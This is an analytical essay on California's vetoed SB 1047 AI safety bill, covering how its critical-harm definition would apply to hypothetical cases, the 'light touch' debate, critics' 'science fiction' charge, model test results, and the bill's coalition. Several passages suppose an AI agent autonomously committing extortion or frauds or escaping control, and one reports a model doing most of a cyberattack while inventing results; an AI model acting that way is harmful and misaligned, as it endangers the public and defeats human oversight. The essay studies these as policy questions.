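Suppose that SB 1047 had become law and that the following incidents happened in California in 2025, each involving a covered model.

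A cyberattack that blacked out part of California, killing nobody but causing $600 million in damage, would have counted as a critical harm if an AI model covered by the bill carried it out or gave precise instructions that the hackers could not reasonably have found elsewhere. It probably would not have counted if the hackers used the model only to write convincing emails to the power company's staff. The bill would also have raised its $500 million damage threshold with inflation from 2026. At 3 percent a year, the threshold would have reached about $615 million in 2032, and the same attack would then have been too small to count.

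A criminal gang uses ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against a chain of clothing shops and causes $900 million in losses. This is probably not a critical harm, even though the loss is 50% larger than the loss from the blackout. Clothing shops are not critical infrastructure, and a model that the gang directs at every step is not acting with limited human oversight. The Attorney General could invoke the catch-all, but the developer would reply that lawmakers deliberately limited the cyberattack category to critical infrastructure, and that a retailer's losses are not a grave harm to public safety. If the gang instead gave an AI agent one short instruction, and the agent chose the victim, broke in and demanded the ransom by itself, the incident would count as autonomous crime, because extortion requires intent and the loss is well over $500 million.

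In a third case, someone builds a pathogen with a model's help and kills 10,000 people, but all the information the model provided is in university textbooks. The weapon and the casualties satisfy the definition, but the exclusion for public information probably removes the case, however many people died. It is unclear what "accessible" means here, because an ordinary person can buy a microbiology textbook without being able to follow it, and the most dangerous thing a model offers may be sustained help with the steps that go wrong. The February test would have handled this better because it depended on whether the attack would have been much harder without the model. Under the final text, the state would have had to argue that the model's advice on a particular failed experiment was new information, even though each fact in it was public. The exclusion would not apply if the model did more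 than provide information, for example by ordering the materials or running the laboratory equipment.

Finally, suppose a model commits a thousand frauds of $600,000 each. The total is $600 million, but each fraud is far below the threshold. If one AI agent planned and carried out all of them with little supervision, the state would have a good case, because the text refers to a model's "conduct" and does not require a single incident. The developer could point out that the cyberattack category expressly includes a "series" of attacks and the autonomous-crime category does not. It could also argue, less convincingly, that stolen money is a loss and not "damage", but the same category lists "property loss" among the results that count. If a thousand unconnected criminals each used the model for one fraud, however, the frauds would be hard to treat as one harm, and human direction would probably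 rule out autonomous crime.

These cases suggest that the definition was clearest about attacks on infrastructure and least clear about biological weapons, which the sponsors mentioned often. Whether a case involving weapons counted as a catastrophe could depend on how a court interpreted one exclusion, regardless of how many people had died.

### A minimum with no maximum

The definition required mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage and set no upper limit on harm. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be a biological weapon that resulted in mass casualties. An AI system that escaped its developers' control and killed everyone by other means would have acted with limited human oversight and done something that would be murder if a human did it. Both would be critical harms, so the bill covered the main scenarios that people worried about extinction have in mind without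 using the word "extinction."

The size of a possible disaster could also have affected what developers had to do. The bill's duty of reasonable care came from negligence law, where courts usually weigh the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and severity of the harm. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of $500 million in damage is an expected loss of $50,000, while the same chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800,000 lives. A developer that took the larger risk seriously would have had to do far more to prevent it. The bill left it to the developer, and eventually a court, to decide whether that risk was real.

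The definition did not cover every existential risk, because humanity could permanently lose its prospects without mass deaths. For example, people might gradually and lawfully hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they could no longer take back control. Because no weapon, cyberattack or crime would be involved, the Attorney General could have relied only on the catch-all. The exclusions also applied no matter how many people died, so a virus built entirely from public information could have killed everyone without counting as a critical harm.

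## What did "light touch" mean, and was it accurate?

When Wiener called SB 1047 "light touch", he mostly meant that he had turned down heavier proposals. The description was accurate by that standard, but less accurate for software companies, which were used to almost no regulation before they released a product.

### What Wiener turned down

In his May letter, Wiener said he had personally rejected three ideas from "major voices in the AI space": requiring companies to get a state licence before releasing a frontier model, making them automatically liable for any damage the model caused, and letting any member of the public sue.

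SB 1047 would have let the developer decide whether a model was safe enough to release, whereas a licensing system gives that decision to the state. The state could still have challenged the developer's decision in court. At a town hall covered in Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* (2024), Wiener said he did not want "the government involved in deciding what models can and can't be training".

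The bill came close to licensing for a time that summer. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. In the analysis that proposed these amendments, the committee's staff wrote that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime". That was true in the sense that the auditors would have been private, but a developer without a certificate could not have released its model. The final text required a yearly audit but no certificate.

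Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes no matter how careful it was. SB 1047 instead required reasonable care, so a developer that had taken sensible precautions could have defended itself even after a disaster.

Wiener expected the Attorney General to sue rarely because the office has limited resources. The bill's final text made one small exception to the rule against private suits, letting employees ask a court to stop a developer from retaliating against them. It also preserved existing rights to sue, so someone injured by a model could still have brought an ordinary negligence claim, perhaps using the developer's published safety protocol as evidence.

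### Old promises and existing law

Wiener also argued that the bill mostly held the largest developers to their own promises. In his July letter, he said those promises needed the force of law because companies might abandon them under new leaders or competitive pressure.

But a promise is more demanding when someone else checks it. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024), Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who supported the bill, identified outside audits and whistleblower protection as the parts that companies disliked. He wrote that the bill "makes real what the companies say they are already doing". That is a good argument for the bill, but it also means the bill asked for more than the companies were already doing.

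Wiener argued that existing law already let people sue the developer of a model of any size for harm of any scale. SB 1047 covered only the largest models and, in most cases, allowed only the Attorney General to sue. Wiener called the liability the bill created "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law".

In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied that existing liability was limited. Software users usually agree to a contract, and courts often defer to it by barring negligence claims for purely economic loss. Calvin addressed part of this in his interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said that a software licence can limit the claims of the person who accepts it, but not those of a stranger whom the software harms. People killed by an engineered virus would not have agreed to any such licence. The firm's point is stronger for large financial losses with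 no physical damage.

Wiener was comparing only who could sue and over what. SB 1047 went much further than negligence law in what it required of developers before any harm occurred. Negligence law does not require a company to write a safety protocol, hire an auditor or be able to shut its product down. The bill's liability would also have been added to existing liability, since the final text expressly kept other legal duties in force.

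Some of SB 1047's less publicised provisions were not "light touch". The Attorney General could seek punitive damages. Developers could not use contracts to pass their liability on to customers, and if a company had unreasonably arranged its subsidiaries to avoid liability, a court could make all of them pay. A senior executive had to sign a yearly statement assessing what critical harms the model might cause and whether the company's precautions might fail.

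### The Andreessen Horowitz letter

Andreessen Horowitz's August letter makes the most detailed case against the "light touch" description. Its best argument is that SB 1047 imposed duties earlier than other laws do. Regulators usually deal with technology once a company offers it to consumers, and even strict product liability applies only to companies that sell or distribute a product. SB 1047's duties began before training and covered developers that never sold their models. The firm was right that this was a large change for the software industry.

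The firm also said the bill would do little good, because making weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes. Ari Kagan, who represented one of the co-sponsors at Wiener's town hall, had already answered this objection. He said a terrorist group planning a catastrophe will not stop because its plan is illegal, and by the time anyone goes to jail "the train has already left the station". This is a good reason to want some precaution before release, but it is not evidence that SB 1047's precautions would have worked.

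The letter was weaker on start-ups. In it, the firm called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because many AI start-ups had raised more than that, but the threshold applied to the cost of the computing used to train one model rather than a company's funding. Calvin replied that a company able to spend that much on one model could afford to test it. The firm also counted three existing models above the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Those models had used that much computing in their original training, whereas the threshold applied to extra training of a model that was already covered, and no covered model existed yet.

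The July text required executives to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury. The firm worried that nervous executives, on their lawyers' advice, would list every conceivable danger, making the statements useless to the state. This was a better argument than the popular claim that founders would go to prison for honest mistakes. Wiener pointed out that perjury requires a deliberate lie, and the firm largely accepted this. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty but still required the same assessments, so the firm's concern would probably still have applied in part.

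The firm had also read the shutdown clause closely. Wiener had said that the duty applied only to models under the developer's control, but the text attached that condition only to "derivatives", a term that included unmodified copies. This already exempted most downloaded copies, and the August text corrected the wording by applying the condition to the original model too. The firm's warning that hackers could exploit a kill switch built into every model was less persuasive, because the Assembly committee had written in June that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model.

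How light the bill was also affected whether it was constitutional. A state law may be invalid if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits, and the firm argued that SB 1047's burdens were "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil". It cited a 2023 Supreme Court case about California's pork rules. Calvin cited the same case in the bill's defense, because the Court had let California ban the sale of pork from out-of-state pigs kept in cruel conditions, though he acknowledged that the decision had been close.

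### Should a motor maker answer for a bomb?

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and investor, objected that the bill regulated AI models rather than their applications, where lawmakers could judge particular risks. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024), he compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every bomb, he wrote, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful.

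When Rodriguez raised a similar comparison with car engines, Calvin replied that an engine maker can be liable if it picks a design that explodes when a safer one was reasonably available. Under SB 1047, a developer's liability would likewise have depended on whether it had taken reasonable care, so it would not have been liable for every misuse. The comparison with motors also fails for the dangers the bill covered, because a person who wants help with a pathogen can ask the model directly, and there may be no separate application for a regulator to inspect.

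Ng's objection is much harder to answer for open models, whose weights anyone can download and change. He pointed out that nobody knew how to stop users from fine-tuning away a model's safeguards. A developer that had to guard against what strangers might do with its model might decide not to publish the weights. Ng made this point to KQED in August, adding that start-ups would have to pay lawyers and auditors to protect them against risks he considered hypothetical.

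The Assembly committee's staff, who supported the bill, noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, according to leaked specifications. OpenAI said that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65 million of the training data. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible until someone else had used almost a third of the minimum computing that defined a covered model. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety across that range.

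Calvin conceded that open developers might find the bill harder to comply with, and he called some of their objections fair. But he described a hypothetical in which Meta tests a future "Llama 7" and finds that it can easily exploit unknown flaws in critical infrastructure. Meta adds a safeguard and publishes the weights, someone removes the safeguard for very little money, and a catastrophe follows. Calvin did not think Meta should be able to say it had no responsibility for something so foreseeable.

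That position is reasonable, but it would not be a light burden for a company in Meta's situation. If no safeguard can survive public release, reasonable care might mean keeping the weights private. Calvin thought such cases would be rare, because they required a model that cost over $100 million, a test that found a catastrophic ability, and no safe way to release the model. He also expected open models below the threshold to keep improving every year. Nearly everyone who used or modified open models would have had no obligations under the bill.

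### What would compliance have cost?

Rodriguez asked Calvin what the requirements would cost. Calvin, who had talked to people familiar with the work, said "single-digit percents" of the training cost was a reasonable estimate. For a model that costs $100 million to train, that means roughly $1 million to $9 million.

Calvin's estimate is only an informed guess, since he worked for a co-sponsor and gave no breakdown. It seems to cover testing and paperwork but not the cost of delaying a release or defending a lawsuit. But several large developers were already doing some of this testing, so their additional cost might have been lower.

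Andreessen Horowitz warned that companies might leave California, noting that Apple and Meta were withholding some AI products from the European Union because of its rules. Calvin replied that those decisions had more to do with competition and privacy law. He said a company would give up the California market only if complying cost more than it earned there, and that SB 1047 was not "remotely close" to that. If his estimate was even roughly right, companies would probably have stayed.

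### How did the amendments change the bill?

Wiener announced the $100 million cost test at the town hall. Until then, the bill had covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models with similar abilities, whatever they cost. As computing became cheaper, that definition would have covered smaller and smaller companies. The cost test prevented this, and in August Wiener added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning that no agency could lower.

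Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* (2024) lists the other late concessions. The amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed regulator that would have received developers' reports and charged them fees, and gave its most important tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. Calvin said companies had worried about "excessive institutional overhead", while Wiener told KQED that the August changes were largely meant to improve the bill's chances during a budget deficit.

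Developers also had to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Assurance sounds more like a promise about the result, while care is about the developer's conduct. The change undercut Wiener's argument in May that SB 1047 would be clearer than negligence law, whose duty of reasonable care he had called "extremely broad and vague". Any extra clarity now had to come from a new list of factors for courts to consider, such as whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of its competitors.

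Some amendments made the bill stricter. The original version let a developer exempt a model from most duties by certifying that it had no hazardous capability. The Assembly committee removed this exemption in June and required outside audits. In May Wiener had told developers that if their tests found nothing alarming, "you're in the clear", but by August those developers would still have needed yearly audits, signed statements and a way to shut the model down. The August amendments also required companies to publish their protocols and audit reports, with some redactions.

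### Could the state still sue before a disaster?

News reports often misdescribed the change to the Attorney General's powers. KQED reported that the state could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, wrote that the state could seek only an injunction, and only after a catastrophe. Tech Policy Press correctly reported that the change reduced the Attorney General's power to seek civil penalties before harm occurs.

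The final text let the Attorney General sue over any violation. The large fines required actual harm or an imminent threat, but the harm did not have to be a critical harm, so one injury could have been enough. A court could issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, without any harm or imminent threat.

In the June version, according to the Assembly committee's summary, injunctions and damages required harm or an imminent threat, but fines did not. In August Wiener moved the condition from injunctions to fines. Calvin described the change to injunctions as a simplification, because California courts already grant them only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. The change may therefore have made little practical difference, but the bill itself no longer barred injunctions before there was harm or an imminent threat.

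Suppose a developer released a covered model without testing it and nothing went wrong. Under the June version, the state could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour. Under the final text, it could have sought such a fine only by showing an imminent threat. It could still have asked a court to order the developer to test the model or withdraw it.

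Wiener had also got this wrong, which made his bill sound lighter. In his July letter he wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". Neither the June version of the bill nor the final text contained that restriction. His May letter was more accurate because it mentioned court orders to prevent an imminent threat.

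### A grave danger and a modest remedy

The Assembly committee's staff warned of human extinction in their June analysis and, on the same page, called the bill's requirements "not onerous". In an open letter quoted by KQED, four prominent supporters praised the bill as "remarkably light-touch" relative to the scale of the risks, but the same description could just as easily have been a complaint. A critic could reasonably ask why it would be enough for companies to write their own safety plans if AI might kill huge numbers of people, and someone who took the danger seriously could ask why the sponsors had not sought more.

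The sponsors' best answer was that nobody knew how large the danger was. Calvin argued that testing and liability suited this uncertainty, because a developer whose model proved harmless would pay little. Kagan said that a company's duties would be "proportional to the amount of risk you're seeing". Under the bill, the developer of a safe model would have to run tests and complete paperwork, but the developer of a dangerous one could not release it until they had reduced the risk to a reasonable level, which might never happen. This would be a severe restriction on a company that had just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

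This is a better reply to the critic than to the worried supporter. The restriction depended on the developer's own tests finding the danger and on the developer judging the results honestly. The fines gave it limited reason to do so. If compliance cost 5 percent of the training cost and the maximum fine for a first violation was 10 percent, a company considering only that fine would save money by complying only if it expected at least a 50 percent chance of paying it. Damages, injunctions and bad publicity would have added pressure, but a company that thought a disaster very unlikely might have discounted those too.

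Calvin acknowledged that the bill was weaker than many of his colleagues thought the danger warranted. He called it "pretty remarkably modest and deferential to companies", and said many people in AI safety wanted licensing, strict liability or government testing. When Rodriguez asked whether more efficient training methods might soon make the thresholds obsolete, Calvin took this as asking why the bill wasn't stronger, and doubted that a stronger one could have passed.

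Wiener told KQED that he would not accept amendments that made the bill weak, and that he was not interested in "passing a symbolic bill". Calvin said the opposition had grown louder despite the concessions. He suspected that many opponents cared less about the bill's details than about what California or other states might require next. If he was right, making this bill lighter could not have reassured them.

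## Why did critics still call the bill science fiction?

Wiener's disclaimers did not settle the argument, partly because one of his co-sponsors was well known for warning about human extinction and many opponents judged the bill by its backers. Nobody had yet used an AI model to produce the weapons or cyberattacks named in the bill on the scale it described, so critics could also call the risks imaginary without considering who backed it.

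Whether the sponsors were privately concerned about extinction was a separate question from whether an AI-designed virus was plausible, and proof about one would not have settled the other.

### Who paid the Center for AI Safety?

The Center had organised the 2023 extinction statement, and VentureBeat reported that year that over 90 percent of the Center's funding came via Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker run by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many EA members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that when someone posted a list of EA-affiliated groups supporting SB 1047, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, replied "EA just doing EA things".

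Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made this case most fully. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, he wrote that the Center had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and had drafted the bill "in all but name". He traced the movement's influence on Wiener to housing. Open Philanthropy was an early funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") campaign for more homes, which Wiener championed, and it had given $500,000 to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored one of his housing bills.

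The housing connection is weak evidence, because the money went to a housing group for housing work and Wiener's support for building homes can be explained without effective altruism. The claim about drafting is stronger, since the subject was technical, but helping with the text is a co-sponsor's job. Calvin said on a podcast in May 2024 that the Center's advocacy arm gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff "made the final call on all of the inclusions". The Assembly's privacy committee then rewrote the central definition in June.

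Pirate Wires, the technology publication that ran Ball's article, also accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest. He testified for the bill on 2 July 2024. Two weeks later Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded, announced its launch with two AI safety products. The bill already required outside audits by then, so Hendrycks stood to gain from a market he had helped to create.

Hendrycks replied that the audits would check whether a company had done what it promised, as an accounting firm might, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Brandon Gorrell, who wrote the article, answered that an auditor would still need test results, which Gray Swan's tools could supply. Gorrell was right, and Hendrycks would have done better to deal with the problem before he testified. Hendrycks soon announced that he would give up his stake, as Ball acknowledged.

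However, a man who wrote a safety bill to sell safety tools would not need to believe in doom. Both accusations can be true, since people have mixed motives, but a financial interest is not evidence of a hidden fear of extinction.

From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* made a cruder argument, attributing the bill to the "baseless, non-empirical concerns of unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries of the Center's staff. It also claimed that the August amendments had abolished the proposed Frontier Model Division "in name only" by renaming it a board, but the division's main tasks had gone to an existing agency. The argument about billionaires would fail even if its details were right, because donors' opinions don't determine whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

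### Hendrycks's 80 percent

Critics often said that Hendrycks put the chance of doom at 80 percent. Daniel Jeffries, who ran the start-up Kentaurus AI, used the figure in a post on X about the bill, in which he called Hendrycks "charming, measured, intelligent and incredibly dangerous".

The number has two origins with different meanings. In a 2023 TIME profile, Hendrycks predicted that an international AI arms race would have an 80 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. That estimate applies only if a race happens. If he thought a race was 75 percent likely, for instance, the chance of catastrophe by that route would be 60 percent.

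*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI and extinction, quotes a statement he also made in 2023: "my p(doom) > 80%, but it has been lower in the past." He added that it had been about 20 percent two years earlier. He states no condition here, but the quotation is too short to show whether he had an arms race in mind. "Doom" in such estimates can also include disasters short of extinction.

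In either version, Hendrycks thought a disaster on that scale was a serious possibility, and his own direct statement made him a doomer in the ordinary sense of the word. He told TIME that he expected to work for at most another 20 years, after which either a machine would have his job or everyone, including him, would be dead. So the critics had not invented his views. Wiener said that he himself was no doomer, but that did not apply to Hendrycks, who headed his co-sponsor's parent organisation.

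But the same profile makes SB 1047 look like an odd way to act on those views. Hendrycks told TIME that the most dangerous competition would be between militaries and that "the corporate labs are potentially a bit of a distraction". SB 1047 would have regulated corporate labs and done almost nothing to slow a military arms race, so it doesn't look like a law designed around his worst fear.

The Center's interest in weapons and other misuse also appears to predate the campaign. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted the dangers into four categories, beginning with malicious use. It came out in June 2023, a month after the extinction statement and eight months before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

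### A supporter says it openly

After the veto, Scott Alexander gave the critics better material than they had found themselves. His account in Astral Codex Ten, based largely on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, openly described existential catastrophes as the bill's target. He also wrote that a former girlfriend had explained AI risk to a state senator, after working out her pitch in the car on the way to his office, and that the senator took it seriously. Alexander counted this as part of the bill's origins.

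He also joked about "our conspiracy" and said the Economic Security group, a co-sponsor, was not part of it. He described the group as a "generic progressive nonprofit" that wanted a public computing cluster, and said "someone made some kind of deal" that combined its wish list with the safety movement's in one bill.

A critic could fairly quote this as an admission that some of the people behind SB 1047 wanted it because of existential risk. It is weaker evidence of the bill's purpose, because Alexander had no official role and used "existential" loosely. Later in the same post he listed AI-fuelled bioterrorism, great-power conflict and even inequality as "smaller" existential risks, though most of these would not threaten humanity as a whole. When he explained why the state should regulate models as well as their applications, his example was al-Qaeda adapting one of Meta's models for terrorism,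 which would have fit Wiener's public case for the bill. Alexander's circle does not seem to have cared much about the careful distinction Wiener drew between existential and catastrophic harm.

### Do the backers' beliefs matter?

The bill's co-sponsors showed that people with different fears can support the same measure. Nobody has produced an extinction estimate from the director of Economic Security California Action, one of those co-sponsors. In a passage that Alexander quoted, Ball complained that some of the Hollywood actors who had backed SB 1047 dismissed the possibility of catastrophic risk. He meant this as a criticism of the coalition, but it also shows that a person could reject the doomers' premise and still support the bill.

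The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that a supporter did not need to be a "Yudkowskyan doomer". The term refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for arguing that AI much smarter than people would kill everyone. Aaronson thought such a doomer might find the bill almost irrelevant, "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". In his view, the bill would help most if the dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond as they did to earlier technologies.

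This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the bill made sense only on doomer assumptions, but it doesn't explain why Hendrycks, who held something close to those assumptions, worked hard for the bill. Aaronson considered one explanation that opponents might give, which was that the bill was a stalking horse. On this view, once lawmakers accepted that people worried about AI catastrophes deserved a say, those people would keep asking for more until they had killed the industry. Aaronson called this the only version of the opponents' case that made sense to him, but he rejected it because the same argument would rule out any regulation of AI.

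He was right that it proves too much as a general rule. But if a bill may be a first step, it is reasonable to ask what its backers want next, and their beliefs are relevant to the bill only for that reason. Ball reported that the Center had earlier proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of SB 1047's threshold. Jeffries told Goldman that officials "could move the threshold up or down". In the final text, however, the $100 million minimum could change only with inflation, so extending the bill to small companies would have required a new law. The backers' beliefs were a reason to read the next bill closely, but not evidence that SB 1047 did something other than what was written in it.

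### Two meanings of "concrete"

Andrew Ng's objection to SB 1047 did not depend on who sponsored it. He told KQED that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". Wiener had written in May that the bill dealt only with "concrete and specific" risks. Wiener used "concrete" to mean that he could say exactly what the harm would be, while Ng used it to mean that the harm was already happening to someone.

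Ng gave examples of AI harms that he thought lawmakers were handling properly in *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), an essay TIME published the week of the Assembly vote. The US Senate had voted unanimously in July for a bill against non-consensual deepfake pornography, and the Federal Trade Commission had acted in August against fake product reviews. He urged Newsom not to give in to "irresponsible fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms", and wanted research to identify the harms before lawmakers legislated against them.

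Waiting for harm before regulating works for fake reviews, because a regulator can study the first thousand and the delay does little damage. But an engineered pandemic might kill a great many people the first time it happens. A reader who commented on Aaronson's post compared SB 1047 to regulating the first car manufacturers before anyone had died in a car accident, but each of those accidents could kill only a few people.

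The advantage of waiting is that people know more when they write the rules. Another of Aaronson's readers pointed out that a company's best defence in court would be to show that it had done the same as everyone else. Companies would therefore copy one another's safety plans, and if the shared plan missed the real danger, they would all miss it. The bill's audits would not have fixed this, because auditors check whether a company meets the bill's requirements and follows its own plan.

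Other critics still focused on the scenario that Wiener had disclaimed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and an opponent of the bill, had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below 0.01 percent. Even if correct, that estimate doesn't cover lesser harms such as blackouts. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in September for Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, called the risk of rogue AI "significantly overstated". He thought people were confusing the ability to sound intelligent with real intelligence. He also described the bill as a measure against rogue AI that applied to "all AI projects", which he said "seems like overkill" for an AI designed to write poetry.

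Lemley was wrong about the bill's reach, since it covered only the most expensive models. He was closer to the truth about rogue AI, because the bill included a category for crimes by autonomous models and required a built-in way to shut a model down. Still, a specialist in technology law was summarising SB 1047 as a rogue-AI bill weeks after Wiener had told Congress and the press that it was not one.

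In her letter of 7 August 2024, Zoe Lofgren identified the demonstrable risks as misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. After the August amendments, she still saw "little evidentiary basis for the bill", according to a statement quoted in From the New World.

### Why a specific harm can still be speculative

Suppose an engineer warns that a particular dam will burst, flood four named streets and do $80 million in damage. The warning is clear, and a court could easily tell afterwards whether those things had happened, but it gives no evidence that the dam is cracked. The detail may even mislead people, because a vivid story tends to feel more likely even though each added detail is one more thing that has to come true.

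The sponsors' examples specified the weapon, the target and the amount of damage. To show the danger was real, they also needed evidence that models added risk beyond what already existed, and that someone would use a model's help and succeed. Wiener had conceded in May that existing models lacked the abilities in question, so there could hardly have been a past attack to cite. For the same reason, the absence of attacks was weak evidence for the critics. Tests of the models were the best evidence either side could hope for.

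### What tests had found by mid-2024

The tests available at the time mostly supported the critics' view of existing models. In January 2024 OpenAI published an experiment in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat, some with only the internet and others with GPT-4 as well. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", and the difference was not statistically significant. The same month the RAND Corporation, a research institute that often works for the US government, reported a similar exercise in which teams planned biological attacks. It found no significant difference between plans made with AI and plans made without it.

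The evidence on hacking was similar. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had shut out five hacking groups linked to foreign governments, and OpenAI said its models gave such groups only limited help beyond what ordinary tools offered. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had predicted in January that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years.

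On 8 August, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, which described its safety tests, rated the model low risk for both biological threats and cybersecurity. Three days later, Wiener warned Lofgren about biological weapons, relying on the trend of improving AI models. One expert he cited had tested a model intensively and said such tools had gone "from absolute crap a year ago to being quite good".

The trend soon gave him some support. On 12 September, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, OpenAI published the system card for its o1 models and rated them medium risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It had found that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which was still well short of helping a novice kill thousands of people. Critics could fairly call the bill's harms hypothetical in the summer of 2024, but that was a poor reason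 to assume they would stay hypothetical.

### What 2025 and 2026 added

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its danger threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which some thirty governments backed, noted that several companies had taken such precautions during 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, had supported SB 1047, but the companies' decisions are on the public record.

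In 2024, the developers' own tests gave them grounds to reassure the public about biological weapons, but by 2025 some of those tests no longer did. This is a large change, though a company that cannot rule out a danger has not shown that the danger exists.

The evidence on cyberattacks was stronger because it included real victims. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, although it sometimes invented results. This was espionage, with no reported deaths and no known damage near $500 million, so it would not have been a critical harm under SB 1047. But after it, nobody could reasonably call an AI system carrying out most of a cyberattack science fiction. It was still uncertain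 whether such an attack could do damage on the scale the bill required.

By the autumn of 2026, even extinction had become a subject for mainstream politicians. Fortune (2026) reported that in September, after safety researchers at Anthropic discussed the danger publicly, Senator Ted Cruz called it "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. Their alarm is evidence about politics, not about what AI can do. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained "doom" as a catch-all for dangers ranging from bad actors weaponising AI to systems escaping human control, so the word covered both Wiener's examples and the Terminator.

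## Did the wording win support?

SB 1047 passed both houses by large margins, did well in most polls and drew support from actors, unions and women's groups. Talking about blackouts and engineered viruses probably made it easier for some of those groups to back the bill. But nobody campaigned for the same bill with extinction as the main argument, so there is nothing to compare the results with. The supporters who explained why they had changed their minds gave other reasons.

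### How much can the votes show?

The bill's widest margin came on 21 May, when the Senate passed it 32 to 1 with seven abstentions. Wiener was already talking about weapons and infrastructure by then, but the sponsors had not yet started telling reporters that the bill was not about killer AI. Senators also had the Judiciary Committee's April analysis, which quoted the extinction statement as a reason to regulate, but the quotation evidently deterred few of them.

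Nine senators opposed the bill when it returned to the Senate in late August, after the disclaimers. The disclaimers probably didn't cause this opposition, because OpenAI, eight Democratic members of Congress and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had all come out against the bill that month.

Party explains more of the result than wording does. Wiener's fellow Democrats held more than three-quarters of the seats in each house. KQED reported that the Assembly Appropriations Committee split along party lines, and The American Prospect found at least two Republicans among the 41 members who first voted for the bill on the Assembly floor. Those 41 members, too, had an official analysis from the Assembly's privacy committee that mentioned human extinction. The milder wording may still have reassured a few hesitant Democrats, but the vote counts can't show whether it did.

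### What reasons did the allies give?

Endorsements are better evidence, because many supporters gave their reasons. SAG-AFTRA, a performers' union with 160,000 members, wrote to Newsom about testing models for their ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure. It also complained of deepfake pornography and the theft of its members' likenesses, and called SB 1047 "a measured first step". According to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024), many screen actors saw generative AI as a threat to their livelihoods, and the technology had been a major sticking point in their 2023 strike. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the letter made the union sound willing to support "basically any anti-AI legislation". His description is a little unkind, but a union with those grievances would probably have backed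 an AI bill that did not mention biological weapons.

The National Organization for Women, which has about 500,000 members, said expert warnings had moved it to act and argued that the dangers would disproportionately harm vulnerable groups, including women. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold Big Tech accountable.

Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women, wrote about a "race to develop the first independent thinking AI", after which it would be too late for guardrails. This is much closer to a warning about loss of control than anything in the sponsors' August press releases. So at least one mainstream ally thought the fear the sponsors were playing down was a good argument to make to a governor.

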